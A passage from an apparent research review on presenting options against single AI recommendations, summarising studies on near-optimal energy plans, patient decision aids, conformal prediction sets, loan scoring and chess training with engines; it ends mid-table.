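Suppose a town needs 100 units of water a day. A unit costs €10 from the river, €11 from wells and €12 from recycled waste water.

| Plan | River | Wells | Recycled | Daily cost |
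|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 100 | 0 | 0 | €1,000 |
| First alternative | 0 | 100 | 0 | €1,100 |
| Second alternative | 50 | 0 | 50 | €1,100 |

With 10 per cent slack, the town can spend up to €1,100. After the software penalises river water, it switches entirely to wells, which just fit the budget. It then penalises both rivers and wells, and takes 50 units of recycled water, the most the town can afford, and the other 50 from the river.

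A council that fears a drought might choose the wells, while one that knows local farmers depend on the groundwater might prefer the mixture. A Pareto front would contain only the cheapest plan, because cost is the model's only objective. MGA gives people who know what the model left out a better chance of finding a plan they can accept, although it doesn't identify those omissions.

Someone still has to decide which differences between the options matter. Lombardi and Pfenninger generated 260 energy system designs for Portugal that varied in their technologies and where these would be built, but a large model has far more possible designs than a computer can produce. They propose that people pick favourites from an initial set, and that software then identifies what is distinctive about those favourites and searches for similar designs. They tested this with invented preferences, such as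 low dependence on imported energy. The test shows that software can produce more designs that fit a known preference, but it didn't involve real people choosing designs.

### Different options against similar ones

Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), in *MGA*, presented experimental evidence that people working with a computer perform better when they see a few different alternatives than when they see a set of similar ones. The experiment used an airline scheduling problem, according to Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*. Planners often get similar options from a *sensitivity analysis*, which makes small changes to a model's assumptions and solves the model again.

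Variety might help because plans that differ are less likely to fail together. Suppose each plan has a 40 per cent chance of being unworkable because of something missing from the model. Three plans that all rely on the river will probably fail together, so the chance of having no workable plan stays close to 40 per cent. If the three plans fail independently, it drops to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent.

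The 1990 study compared two kinds of option set. Its results support making the options different from one another when a tool offers several, but they don't show that people choose better from several options than with a single recommendation.

### A town choosing its energy supply

Researchers have seldom shown the alternatives that MGA generates to the people affected. Vågerö and colleagues did so in Longyearbyen, an isolated Arctic town on Svalbard that is replacing its coal-based energy supply. They computed 56,050 workable energy systems in advance, then asked 126 residents, about 5 per cent of the population, to design one they liked. Residents moved five sliders, for investment in wind, solar, heat storage and hydrogen and for spending on imported green fuels, and the screen updated the cost, emissions, energy prices, visual impact, land use and vulnerability to interruptions. The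 sliders allowed only systems that could meet the town's needs.

Residents considered more than cost when choosing a system. Most wanted low emissions, and about half named vulnerability or the electricity price as a priority. Residents who prioritised a measure chose systems that did better on it, on average, than the systems other residents chose. The only exception was the price of heat. This is some evidence that people can use such a tool to pursue what they care about.

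The costs are harder to interpret. The median resident's system cost 91 per cent more than the cheapest one, but when asked how much extra cost was acceptable, residents gave a median answer of 15 per cent. Vågerö and colleagues suggest that residents may not have expected to pay, since the Norwegian government heavily subsidises the town. They also suggest that residents may have anchored on the arbitrary design they all started from.

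The sliders may have contributed too. They allowed systems costing up to 125 per cent more than the cheapest, and most combinations of five sliders are far from the cheapest design. If extra cost rose in proportion to a design's distance from the cheapest one, the share of designs within x per cent of the lowest cost would be (x/125)⁵. Only about one design in 40,000 would be within 15 per cent, and half would cost at least 109 per cent more. The real costs won't follow this formula exactly, and the screen did mark the cheapest setting on each slider. Still, someone concentrating on emissions could easily have ended up with an expensive system without deciding that it was worth the money. A slack of 15 or 20 per cent would have kept residents closer to what they said they would pay.

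Some residents wanted options the tool didn't have, including coal, nuclear power and lower consumption. The researchers had left out coal for political reasons and nuclear power as impractical for so small a town. Nobody was shown a recommended system, so the study can't show whether residents would have chosen differently with a recommendation.

### Galleries of cars

Designers can also draw ideas from varied options. Walton, Evans and colleagues, in *From Metrics to Meaning*, put a free program, the Genetic Car Designer, online and analysed 808 sessions. Users tried to design a simple two-dimensional car that would travel as far as possible in 30 seconds. An algorithm kept combining and altering designs, and users could leave it to run, edit cars themselves or open galleries of earlier designs.

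Three of the galleries used a method called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best design of each kind. For example, it divided cars into 12 groups by average wheel size and showed the car that had travelled furthest in each group. A fourth gallery showed earlier designs at random.

| Sessions | Average length | Average improvement on the best starting car |
|---|---|---|
| No gallery viewed | 9.4 minutes | 197% |
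| At least one gallery viewed | 22.5 minutes | 373% |

Walton and colleagues conclude that the galleries increased engagement and led to better designs. But users chose whether to open a gallery, and in half of all sessions they gave the algorithm no input. Someone who was already enjoying the program would probably stay longer and explore more of it. Longer sessions also gave the algorithm more time to improve the cars. Per minute, cars improved by about 17 percentage points in sessions with a gallery and 21 in those without. The extra time could account for much of the galleries' apparent benefit, although improvement may slow as a session goes on, so the lower rate doesn't show that galleries were useless.

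A follow-up with 12 engineering students fixed the starting cars and the number of rounds. It found no significant link between how much students used the galleries and how good their cars were. With 12 people, a correlation would have to be about 0.58 or higher to be significant, so the galleries could still have had a moderate effect. Every student had access to the galleries, and neither study randomly assigned people to work with or without them.

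The better evidence is about which designs to show. Users who worked with the galleries online took between 15 and 23 per cent of their selected designs from each MAP-Elites gallery and 9 per cent from the random one, although they spent about as long looking at each. However, MAP-Elites picks designs that are good as well as varied, so users may have been responding to quality. Distance was the only measure of success, so the study provides little evidence about choices between conflicting priorities.

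### Patient decision aids

The evidence on laying out options is much stronger in medicine. A *patient decision aid* is a leaflet, video or website that makes clear to patients that they have a decision to make, describes the options with their benefits and harms, and helps them work out what matters to them. The review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) combined 209 randomised trials, with 107,698 participants, covering 71 decisions such as whether to have a joint replaced or be screened for cancer.

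| Outcome | Effect compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 |
| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 |
| Informed choice that fits the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 |
| Passive role, with the clinician in control | 0.72 times as likely | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 |
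| Regret | 1.2 points lower | 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher | 22 |
| Length of consultation, aid used during it | 1.5 minutes longer | 0.8 to 2.2 longer | 8 |
| Length of consultation, aid used beforehand | 3.0 minutes shorter | 7.8 shorter to 1.9 longer | 5 |

If 40 in 100 patients made an informed choice that fitted their values under usual care, about 70 would do so with a decision aid. The reviewers rate this evidence as moderately certain and the evidence on knowledge as highly certain. Because the measure requires a choice to be both informed and in line with the patient's values, some of the gain may reflect better knowledge rather than a better fit with values.

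The differences in regret, and in the length of consultations when patients used an aid beforehand, could be due to chance. Using the aid during the consultation added a minute and a half, which is a small increase, especially compared with the investors who took twice as long when AI commented on their own plans.

These trials are the best evidence that laying out options can help people choose in line with their values, but they did not compare aids with a single recommendation. Cochrane, the organisation behind the review, says usual care might mean general information or nothing at all. An aid also combines several kinds of help, so patients might have gained as much from a clear account of the risks alone, or from the exercise on values alone. In many of the trials, patients could presumably still ask their doctor what to do.

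### When the doctor recommends

In *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002) gave 102 volunteers imaginary medical cases in which one treatment was plainly better for their health. The doctor recommended that treatment, recommended against it or made no recommendation. The recommendations significantly influenced the volunteers' choices and could lead them to choose the worse treatment. Following a recommendation to the worse treatment was over-reliance of the kind found in experiments with AI.

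Other experiments used decisions that depend on the patient's priorities. In Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues (2020), *The impact of a physician’s recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, 201 people, nearly all of them students, imagined that they had torn a knee ligament. They read about surgery and physiotherapy, which work equally well for most people with this injury, and said which they preferred. A doctor in a video then recommended one of the two, chosen at random. Participants' preferences shifted towards the recommended treatment, even though the researchers had made them aware that their personal preferences should count.

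People may not notice that a recommendation has reduced their part in the decision. Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues (2021), in *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally*, showed 684 people a video of a doctor describing two treatments. In some versions, the doctor also spoke of "very good experiences" with one of them. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 meant a firm preference for that treatment, the average preference was 4.7 with the remark and 5.3 without it. Yet people felt about equally able to take part in the decision either way (5.0 and 5.1 out of 7). The shift was small, but so was the remark, in a video of about four minutes. A hospital therefore can't find out whether its doctors are steering patients just by asking patients whether they felt involved.

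Recommendations seem to matter in real consultations too. The medical news site MDedge reports on men with prostate cancer who could have either treatment or monitoring. Of the 118 who had wanted only monitoring before they saw the doctor, 54 per cent received it. Of the 119 with no stated preference, 46 per cent had treatment and 54 per cent did not. Peter Ubel, who also worked on the 2002 experiment, said the doctors' recommendations strongly influenced what the men received, while the men's earlier leanings had no influence.

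Some of these men may have had good reasons to change their minds. A man who wants monitoring might choose treatment after learning that his cancer is aggressive, which would suggest that the consultation had worked. But Meinhardt and colleagues describe a study by Scherr and colleagues in which doctors' recommendations for prostate cancer depended mainly on the patient's age and biopsy, not on what the patient wanted. If the doctor hasn't considered the patient's priorities, a patient who follows the recommendation is accepting someone else's priorities.

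Withholding a recommendation also has drawbacks. Meinhardt and colleagues cite evidence that patients can be less satisfied and less certain when the doctor doesn't recommend anything. In their own experiment, certainty and satisfaction rose more when the recommendation agreed with what people already thought. A doctor could therefore ask about the patient's priorities first and then recommend the treatment that fits them, which is close to the "value-flexible" software that McDougall proposed.

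### From doctors and leaflets to AI

The results of the decision aid trials probably apply to software that shows the same checked content on a screen, but they apply less well to a chatbot that writes a new list of options for each patient. Experts can check a leaflet once and correct it for everyone, but nobody checks each chatbot answer before the patient reads it. If the list omits a good option, the patient could feel well informed without knowing that option exists. This is a real risk, because the 21 language models did poorly at listing alternative diagnoses.

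The experiments with doctors suggest which way an AI recommendation might push people, but not how far. Patients may trust a doctor because the doctor is trained, has legal duties or knows them, and they may trust an AI system more or less than a doctor. The jet-engine bracket study provides some direct evidence, since arbitrary AI suggestions swayed engineers comparing two objectives but not those comparing three.

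In *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), an early study of alternatives supplied by AI, participants saw several results that an AI agent could have reached by analysing data in different ways. Five said that seeing alternatives gave them a greater sense of control. Participants rarely thought of alternatives themselves, which is a good reason for software to supply them.

They did not all use the alternatives well. Seven took the spread of results as a sign of greater uncertainty, which is usually sensible. But five settled on the middle result, four tried to find the one correct analysis, and one picked the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs. On a question of fact, having several alternatives can make it easier for people to choose the answer they already wanted.

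One participant wanted the AI to mark its recommendation and still show the other results, in case they disagreed with it. That would save effort, but in the word-puzzle experiment, tools for exploring alternatives did not undo the influence of a recommendation.

### Too many options

More options can also make choosing harder, a problem known as *choice overload*. In a well-known 2000 experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, about 30 per cent of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought a jar, compared with 3 per cent at a display of 24. *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024) found that people felt more overwhelmed and confused as the number of options grew, and were most satisfied with medium-sized sets.

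Choice overload is far from universal. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis and found that the average effect of a larger set was close to zero, with wide variation between experiments. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman looked for the causes of this variation and found that overload was more likely when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult, and when people are unsure what they want.

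Trade-off exploration is supposed to help people who don't yet know their priorities and face options with no clear winner. These people have the most to gain from seeing alternatives, but they may also be the most easily overwhelmed by them.

A few distinct options should avoid most of this difficulty. Four options make 6 pairs to compare, and 16 make 120. MGA also leaves out near-copies, so a short list can still cover quite different possibilities. Xexakis and Trutnevyte (2019), in *Are interactive web-tools for environmental scenario visualization worth the effort?*, provide some support for keeping the set small. They gave 313 people scenarios for Switzerland's electricity supply in 2035. One group explored a large database with an interactive tool, and the other read about four scenarios with storylines. The group with the tool did worse on a quiz and reported no better understanding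 or engagement. The storylines may have helped as much as the smaller number of scenarios, and the quiz tested understanding, not the quality of a choice.

Showing the options in stages does not reliably solve the problem. Georgia Tech describes experiments in which people chose between cards with different chances of a payoff. According to Besedes, one of the researchers, people tend to do better with a smaller set than with 16 options at once. But when they made a choice and then repeatedly compared it with newly added options, they did no better than when they saw all the options together. Besedes suggests that they stuck with their first choice to avoid making a new decision, even when a better option was added. A tool that offers three or four plans should therefore probably show them side by side, because the first plan shown may otherwise work much like a recommendation.

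## Systems that narrow the options to a short list

A short list can also help with questions that have one right answer. The software removes the unlikely answers, and the person chooses among the rest. Researchers call the list a *prediction set* when it contains the right answer with a chosen probability.

A doctor who sees a single recommendation has to decide each time whether to trust it. Some researchers go further than offering a short list instead, and require people to choose from it. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*. If people could choose anything else, good results would depend on their knowing when to leave the list, whereas the requirement means they only have to tell the remaining answers apart.

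### How conformal prediction builds a list

The usual method, *conformal prediction*, works with any model that gives each possible answer a probability, even if those probabilities are unreliable. It needs past cases that have known answers and were not used to train the model.

1. Give each past case a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer. A high score means the model gave the truth little chance.
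2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. Multiply n + 1 by the target, such as 90 per cent, and round up. The score in that position is the cut-off.
3. For a new case, list every answer for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose a skin clinic has nine past cases, with scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.11, 0.18, 0.26, 0.39, 0.57 and 0.80. For a 90 per cent target, the cut-off is the ninth-lowest score (10 × 0.9 = 9), which is 0.80. A diagnosis goes on the list if its probability is at least 20 per cent.

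| New patient | Harmless mole | Melanoma | Wart-like growth | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 6% | 1% | Mole |
| 2 | 66% | 31% | 3% | Mole, melanoma |
| 3 | 48% | 30% | 22% | All three |

The method works because a new patient from the same population as the old ones is equally likely to have a score in any of ten positions: below all nine old scores, between any two neighbours, or above them all. The list misses the true diagnosis only when the new score is above all nine, which happens one time in ten. Nine cases are too few for a 95 per cent target, because the cutoff would be at position 9.5, rounded up to 10, and there is no tenth score. The list would then have to include every diagnosis.

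The 90 per cent is an average over patients and doesn't apply to each one. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients have common conditions and the list includes the right diagnosis for 78 of them, while the other 20 have rare conditions and the list includes it for 12. The clinic has met its target, but a patient with a rare condition has only a 60 per cent chance that the list includes the right diagnosis. Hullman, Wu and colleagues note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) that some applied papers wrongly describe the guarantee as "personalized".

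It is also an average over the different sets of past cases the clinic could have used to set the cut-off. With only nine cases, there is a 13 per cent chance (0.8⁹) that the short list will include the right diagnosis for fewer than 80 per cent of future patients. More cases reduce this risk, but they don't help if the clinic starts to see a different kind of patient.

### When people can ignore the list

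In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested such lists with 450 online participants. Each did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, picking the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. A third had no help, a third saw the model's three most probable answers, and a third saw a conformal list. The researchers set the conformal target so that both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often. Participants could still choose an answer that wasn't listed.

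The last three rows give differences in accuracy as Cohen's d, which, like Hedges' g, divides the difference by the standard deviation.

| | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top answer correct | 83% | 67% | 91% |
| Average length of conformal list | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Three answers against no help | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Conformal list against no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
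| Conformal list against three answers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the difference of 0.3. In the emotion task, for example, people were right 59 per cent of the time with conformal lists and 55 per cent with three answers. Conformal lists made people clearly faster only in the names task.

Yet people with lists did worse than the model alone on names and in the emotion task, where the model's top answer would have been right 67 per cent of the time. They beat the model on photographs, where people were better even without help. This is the same split as in the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, so a list that people can ignore doesn't seem to remove the difficulty of working with a stronger AI.

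The trial didn't compare lists with single recommendations, so it can't show that lists are better. Conformal lists helped most when they contained only one answer, which makes them recommendations. Part of their advantage may have come from giving a single answer when the model was confident. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with longer conformal lists, fewer lists had just one answer and accuracy fell to 57 per cent.

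The lists could also mislead. On objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people given conformal lists tended to do worse than people without help.

### When people must choose from the list

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compares two versions of a system that uses conformal prediction to narrow the options to a short list. In the strict version, participants had to choose from the list. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and pick any category. The 2,751 online participants gave 194,407 answers, sorting distorted photographs into 16 categories. People without help were right 76.0 per cent of the time, and the AI alone was right 84.8 per cent of the time.

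The strict version was more accurate than the lenient one at every target that gave competitive results, even though a person who must choose from the list is certain to be wrong whenever the right answer isn't on it. This can happen because people who are allowed to leave the list sometimes do so when it contains the right answer. Suppose that in 100 photographs, a participant with the lenient version correctly answers 2 whose lists lacked the right answer, but wrongly leaves the list in 6 others. If the participant would get 4 of those 6 right with the strict version, switching to it would give a net gain of 2 right answers.

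Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez offer a similar explanation. In the lenient version, people chose a correct answer that was missing from the list less often than they answered wrongly when the correct answer was listed. That comparison slightly overstates the lenient version's disadvantage, since some of those wrong answers were also on the list and the strict version would have allowed them. Directly comparing the two versions' accuracy gives better evidence.

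The target matters in the strict version because a longer list omits the right answer less often but is harder to choose from. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore search for the target that makes people most accurate. To speed up the search, they assume that anyone who finds the right answer in a long list would also find it in a shorter list that still contains it. One response then gives information about many lists. The assumption is plausible, since participants were generally more accurate with shorter lists that included the right answer, except on easy photographs.

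The study used one task, included no specialists, and had no group that saw only one recommendation. It shows that restricting people to the list can work better than letting them choose outside it, at least when the AI is more accurate than they are.

Maximising average accuracy can also produce an undesirable list. De Toni and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, which could be diseases, with probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The doctor can't recognise the first disease and has to guess when a patient has it. The doctor often mistakes the other two for the first, but never for each other.

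| List | How often the doctor is right |
|---|---|
| First disease only | 40% |
| First and second | 41% |
| All three | 49% |
| Second and third | 60% |

The list that leads to the most accurate diagnoses overall leaves out the most probable disease. The doctor then always diagnoses the second and third diseases correctly but always misses the first, which affects 40 per cent of patients. If the first disease is the dangerous one, patients could die because of this list, even though it raises the doctor's score.

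Conformal prediction based on the model's probabilities would not produce that list, because it never drops an answer while keeping a less probable one. De Toni and colleagues propose an alternative method that can do this, though it always keeps the most probable answer. They tested it only in simulations. A hospital using such a method could require certain diseases to stay on the list even if this lowered average accuracy.

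### Fighting a wildfire

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the strict design to a series of decisions. In the study, 1,600 people recruited online each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player put out the fire on one burning tile, and then the fire could spread from the others. The final score was the number of healthy tiles left.

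An AI trained on the game rated every burning tile, and the software rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Players could choose only tiles rated within ε of the best one, apart from a small random adjustment. Suppose four tiles have ratings of 1.00, 0.93, 0.70 and 0. If ε is 0.1, the player can choose either of the first two. If ε is 0, the AI in effect makes the decision, and if ε is 1, the player can choose any burning tile.

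Players did best with ε at around 0.1. Their average result was 29.65 per cent better than that of people playing without restrictions and 2.31 per cent better than the AI's own. The result is essentially the number of tiles that caught fire, so players with the restricted choice lost roughly 30 per cent fewer tiles than unrestricted players.

This is evidence of complementarity, even though the AI was far better than people on their own. The small margin over the AI is less certain than the large one over people. The researchers tried dozens of values of ε and reported the best result, which tends to exaggerate the advantage because that result was probably due partly to chance. But players using the system beat the AI at several values, so chance is less likely to explain the whole margin. Testing only the chosen value with a new group of players would give a cleaner estimate.

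The game did not include a group that saw the AI's preferred tile and could ignore it, so the results don't show whether taking options away works better than recommending one. The researchers also didn't report whether players felt the decisions were their own.

An organisation that cared only about the score could run the AI alone and lose about 2 per cent. Narrowing the choice is more attractive to an organisation that wants people involved, because it can avoid the loss of accuracy that often comes with giving them the final say. But people decide little if the software has already removed most of the options.

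Removing actions also raises a problem that removing diagnoses does not. The AI's ratings depend on what the game rewards, and the game counts every tile equally. In a real fire, a commander might want to protect the tile next to a village even if that meant losing more forest, but this system might make that tile unavailable.

### What a list leaves out

Hullman and colleagues question whether prediction sets are better than well-presented probabilities. A list doesn't show which of its answers are more likely, so people have no single best way to use it. Someone who knows the probabilities can consider both how likely each mistake is and how serious it would be.

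In the skin clinic, the model gives patient 1 a 6 per cent probability of melanoma, but the list contains only "mole". A doctor whose evidence threshold for a biopsy is 5 per cent should order one, but the list doesn't show the melanoma risk that justifies it. A higher target might put melanoma on the list, but it would also add other unlikely diagnoses for many patients.

Lists suit people who want to avoid the worst outcome. Hullman and colleagues cite a theoretical result that such a person can treat every listed answer as possible and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. For patient 2, whose list includes melanoma, this rule would probably mean a biopsy, but it does not protect patient 1.

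A doctor may also have information the model wasn't given. If patient 1 mentions that the mole has started to bleed, the doctor should take melanoma more seriously, but the clinic's 90 per cent figure doesn't reflect this. With a strict list, the doctor still couldn't diagnose melanoma.

However, probabilities help only if they are accurate, and Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that getting reliable ones for many possible answers can take a huge amount of data. People may also use them badly. The practical difference between prediction sets and probabilities may also be small. In one image-labelling experiment that Hullman and colleagues describe, prediction sets raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points over ranked answers with probabilities, and that was on unfamiliar kinds of image.

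The council needs to know what it would give up by choosing each clinic site, and neither lists nor probabilities show this. Conformal prediction also needs past cases with known right answers, and no such record exists for choices between cost and travel time. A council could treat earlier councils' choices as the right answers, but the method would then list the sites those councils would probably have picked, passing on their priorities without showing what they were.

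### Fewer grades of advice

Software can instead simplify the AI's advice and leave every option open. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes replacing a detailed score with a few grades, divided at a carefully chosen threshold. The method was tested with 149 American loan specialists, who had an average of 12 years' experience. They decided whether to approve real past loan applications and earned 10 cents per correct decision. Approval was correct if the borrower had repaid on time.

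Each specialist judged ten applications with each kind of help, in random order. The AI's score, from 0 to 100, estimated the chance that the borrower would repay on time.

| Help from the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Full score | 70% |
| Above or below 30 | 69% |
| Above or below 50 | 74% |
| Above or below 70 | 67% |

The threshold of 50, which the researchers' theory had predicted would work best, led to significantly better decisions than any other version. Its advantage over the full score shrank from 4 points to about 3 after adjusting for differences between the applications. Specialists also decided about 3 seconds faster with the threshold than with the full score. But the AI alone would have been right 82 per cent of the time, and approving everyone 66 per cent.

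Removing information can help when people give the AI too little weight. For example, a specialist who leans towards refusing an applicant might see a score of 55 as weak support for approval and refuse. The specialist is more likely to approve if told only that the score is "above 50", which could also mean 90. This improved decisions in the experiment because the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked. If they had interviewed the applicants, giving the AI more weight could have made some decisions worse.

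The version that worked best was very close to a single recommendation. Correct approvals and correct refusals earned the same bonus, so specialists should have approved any loan that was more likely than not to be repaid, and "above 50" amounted to "approve". The experiment is evidence that a recommendation can work better than a probability, even for experienced professionals. The effect may not be general, since people in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment did about as well with three probability levels as with the exact probability.

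A lender that fears bad loans more than lost business needs a stricter threshold. Specialists can apply one if they see the full score, but not if they see only "above 50". When Dreyfuss and Hoong let the specialists choose their own help, 69 chose the full score, 45 chose a two-grade version and 35 chose no AI.

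## Chess players after the help stops

The loan specialists who saw "above 50" were, in effect, still getting a verdict. Software can instead warn people that a decision is important and leave them to make it. Chess is a good test of such warnings because each move shapes the decisions that follow, so researchers can see how people play once the help has stopped. Chess programs, known as engines, are also far stronger than any person and can judge the quality of every move.

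### A revealed move or a warning

In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. They also reported it in a 2025 working paper, *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*. The players ranged from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held official master titles. They all played whole games. In some, the software revealed the best move at certain critical moments, in others it only warned that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

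Both kinds of help were better than none. Revealed moves helped most at the time, but players then made more mistakes on the moves that followed and took longer over them. Warnings helped less at the critical moment, but they led players to slow down and think, and play was stronger on the moves that followed.

Experts got over 70 per cent as much benefit from warnings as from revealed moves, while weaker players gained less from warnings. A warning only helps a player who can then find the move. For example, an expert might find the best move in 50 per cent of critical positions without help and in 86 per cent after a warning, a gain of 36 percentage points. Revealing the move would add 50 points, so the warning provides 72 per cent of the benefit. A novice who goes from 20 to 36 per cent after a warning gains 16 of a possible 80 points, or 20 per cent of the benefit.

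A warning is still a substantial hint, because in an ordinary game nobody tells a player that there is something to find. The software can give a warning only because it has already worked out the best move, so warnings need an AI about as good as one that makes recommendations. A less accurate system could direct attention to the wrong moments, or falsely reassure the player by giving no warning at a dangerous one.

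Like trade-off exploration, a warning doesn't name a best option, but it doesn't show any options either, so the player has to think of them. Chess players also agree on the goal, which is to win, whereas the council has to decide how much a shorter journey is worth. The experiment is good evidence that withholding a recommendation can help people think, but not that they would choose better with a chart of alternatives.

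The experiment is useful for what it shows about the players, but it is not evidence of complementarity either, because an engine playing alone would have won more games.

### Two explanations for the weaker play

Poulidis and colleagues think revealed moves led players to put in less effort, which left them unprepared for what came next. One participant, quoted in the version of the article on INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's website, said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." This resembles the loss of effort that contributes to over-reliance, except that here the advice was right and the harm came later.

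But these players took longer to move, and players who had stopped thinking would probably have moved quickly. They may have been catching up on analysis they had skipped, or the engine's move may have led to a position they couldn't handle, however hard they thought.

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) studied this second possibility. An engine chooses its move assuming that perfect play will follow. Suppose its move wins if the player then finds three difficult moves in a row, and loses otherwise. If the player finds each one with probability p, the engine's move is worth p³ points, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A quieter move leads to a simple position worth 0.70 points on average.

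| Player | Chance of finding each difficult move | Engine's move | Quiet move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club player | 80% | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Master | 95% | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The master should follow the engine, but the club player should play the quiet move. Narayanan and colleagues calculate the benefit of recommending move a in position s as:

gain = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the player's expected score after move a if the player makes all the later moves. V is the expected score if the player also chooses this move. If V is 0.55 for the club player, the quiet move gains 0.15 and the engine's move loses 0.04. Revealing the objectively best move would then be worse than giving no help. A *value-aware* recommendation is the move with the largest gain for that player.

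To estimate Q and V, the researchers trained a model to imitate players of different strengths, using 256 million positions from the chess website Lichess. They then simulated games in which the software chose a single move. Value-aware moves beat those of Stockfish, a leading engine, at every level, by just over 2 percentage points for weak players (rated 800) and about 0.3 points for strong ones (rated 2400).

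The engine's moves became the better choice when the software intervened often, because the player then had fewer chances to make mistakes. Value-aware moves remained better for players rated 800 even when the software chose half the moves, but for players rated 2400 they remained better only when it chose up to about 5 per cent of them.

The researchers also tested the idea with 20 members of local chess clubs, who played 600 games. Each game started from a position in which one move had already been chosen for the player, either Stockfish's, the value-aware one or a typical human one. The player then finished the game against a model that imitated human opponents. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more with value-aware moves than with either alternative. In the weakest group, the advantage over Stockfish's moves was more than 35 percentage points. Among players rated between 2000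 and 2400, the researchers found no difference between value-aware moves and Stockfish's.

Players in this experiment couldn't follow advice lazily, so reduced effort can't explain the result. Strong moves can lead people into positions they play badly, but the researchers deliberately picked positions where they expected value-aware moves to have an advantage of at least 20 points. In their simulations of randomly chosen positions, the advantage was only about 0.3 to 2.5 points. Unsuitable moves may therefore explain only a small part of the weaker play that Poulidis and colleagues found, although critical moments could well be riskier than average.

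Warnings led to stronger later play than revealed moves did, even though a player who finds the best move after a warning reaches the same position as one who was shown it. This gives some support to the effort explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the players who found the move probably understood the position best, and the others ended up in different positions. A better test would randomly reveal either the engine's move or a value-aware one, and have half the players analyse the position first. The main problem would be lack of effort if analysis restored their later play, or the recommendation itself if value-aware moves did.

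The answer matters for design. If players stop thinking, software should hold back the move or make them think first. If the move doesn't suit them, software can keep recommending but choose a different move. But Narayanan and colleagues note that moves chosen to suit players' current abilities may keep them from meeting the situations they need to learn from.

### Twelve weeks with a button

Players can play worse for a few moves without losing skill. Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani studied longer-term learning in a 12-week training experiment. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the participants were 216 chess club members with at least a year of training, about half of them aged 18 or younger. They received $10 for taking part and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

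In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all students practised against an engine matched to their level and received warnings at critical positions. After moving, they learned whether they had found the best move, and if they hadn't, the software showed and explained it. Some students, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it.

Students without the button improved by 64 per cent, and those with it by 30 per cent. The students with the button played better during training, but the others gradually caught up and did substantially better in tests without AI. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the difference persisted in tests weeks after training ended.

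Students also used the button more over time, from about five requests per game in the first week to 11 in the last, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Students knew this was bad for them. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one said. When asked what training they would prefer in future, 40 per cent of the students with the button chose a version with no tips.

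Some of the difference may reflect less practice, because students with the button completed 24 per cent fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would have reduced the gain from 64 to about 49 per cent. That would account for 15 of the 34 percentage points, and the remaining 19 would have to come from learning less per game.

The researchers attribute the harm to requests for help on problems that were difficult but within the student's reach. Requests on problems that were trivial or far too hard had little effect on learning. These findings are less certain than the overall result because students chose when to ask for help. Students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less, but stronger players lost no less than beginners.

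This is evidence of slower learning rather than lost skill, because both groups improved. Glessmer notes that they also improved more than club members who didn't use the platform. That comparison is weaker, since people who agreed to take part may have been keener to begin with.

The experiment also doesn't show that recommendations prevent learning. Students without the button still saw the best move whenever they missed it, but only after trying to find it themselves. A similar distinction appeared in school mathematics. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that unguided access to GPT-4 during practice lowered students' later exam results, but that the harm disappeared when the researchers instructed the system to encourage active work.

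### Learning from explanations alone

Trying first doesn't always lead to learning. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments in which people made nutrition decisions with help from a simulated AI.

| Help given | Better decisions with the help | Learning |
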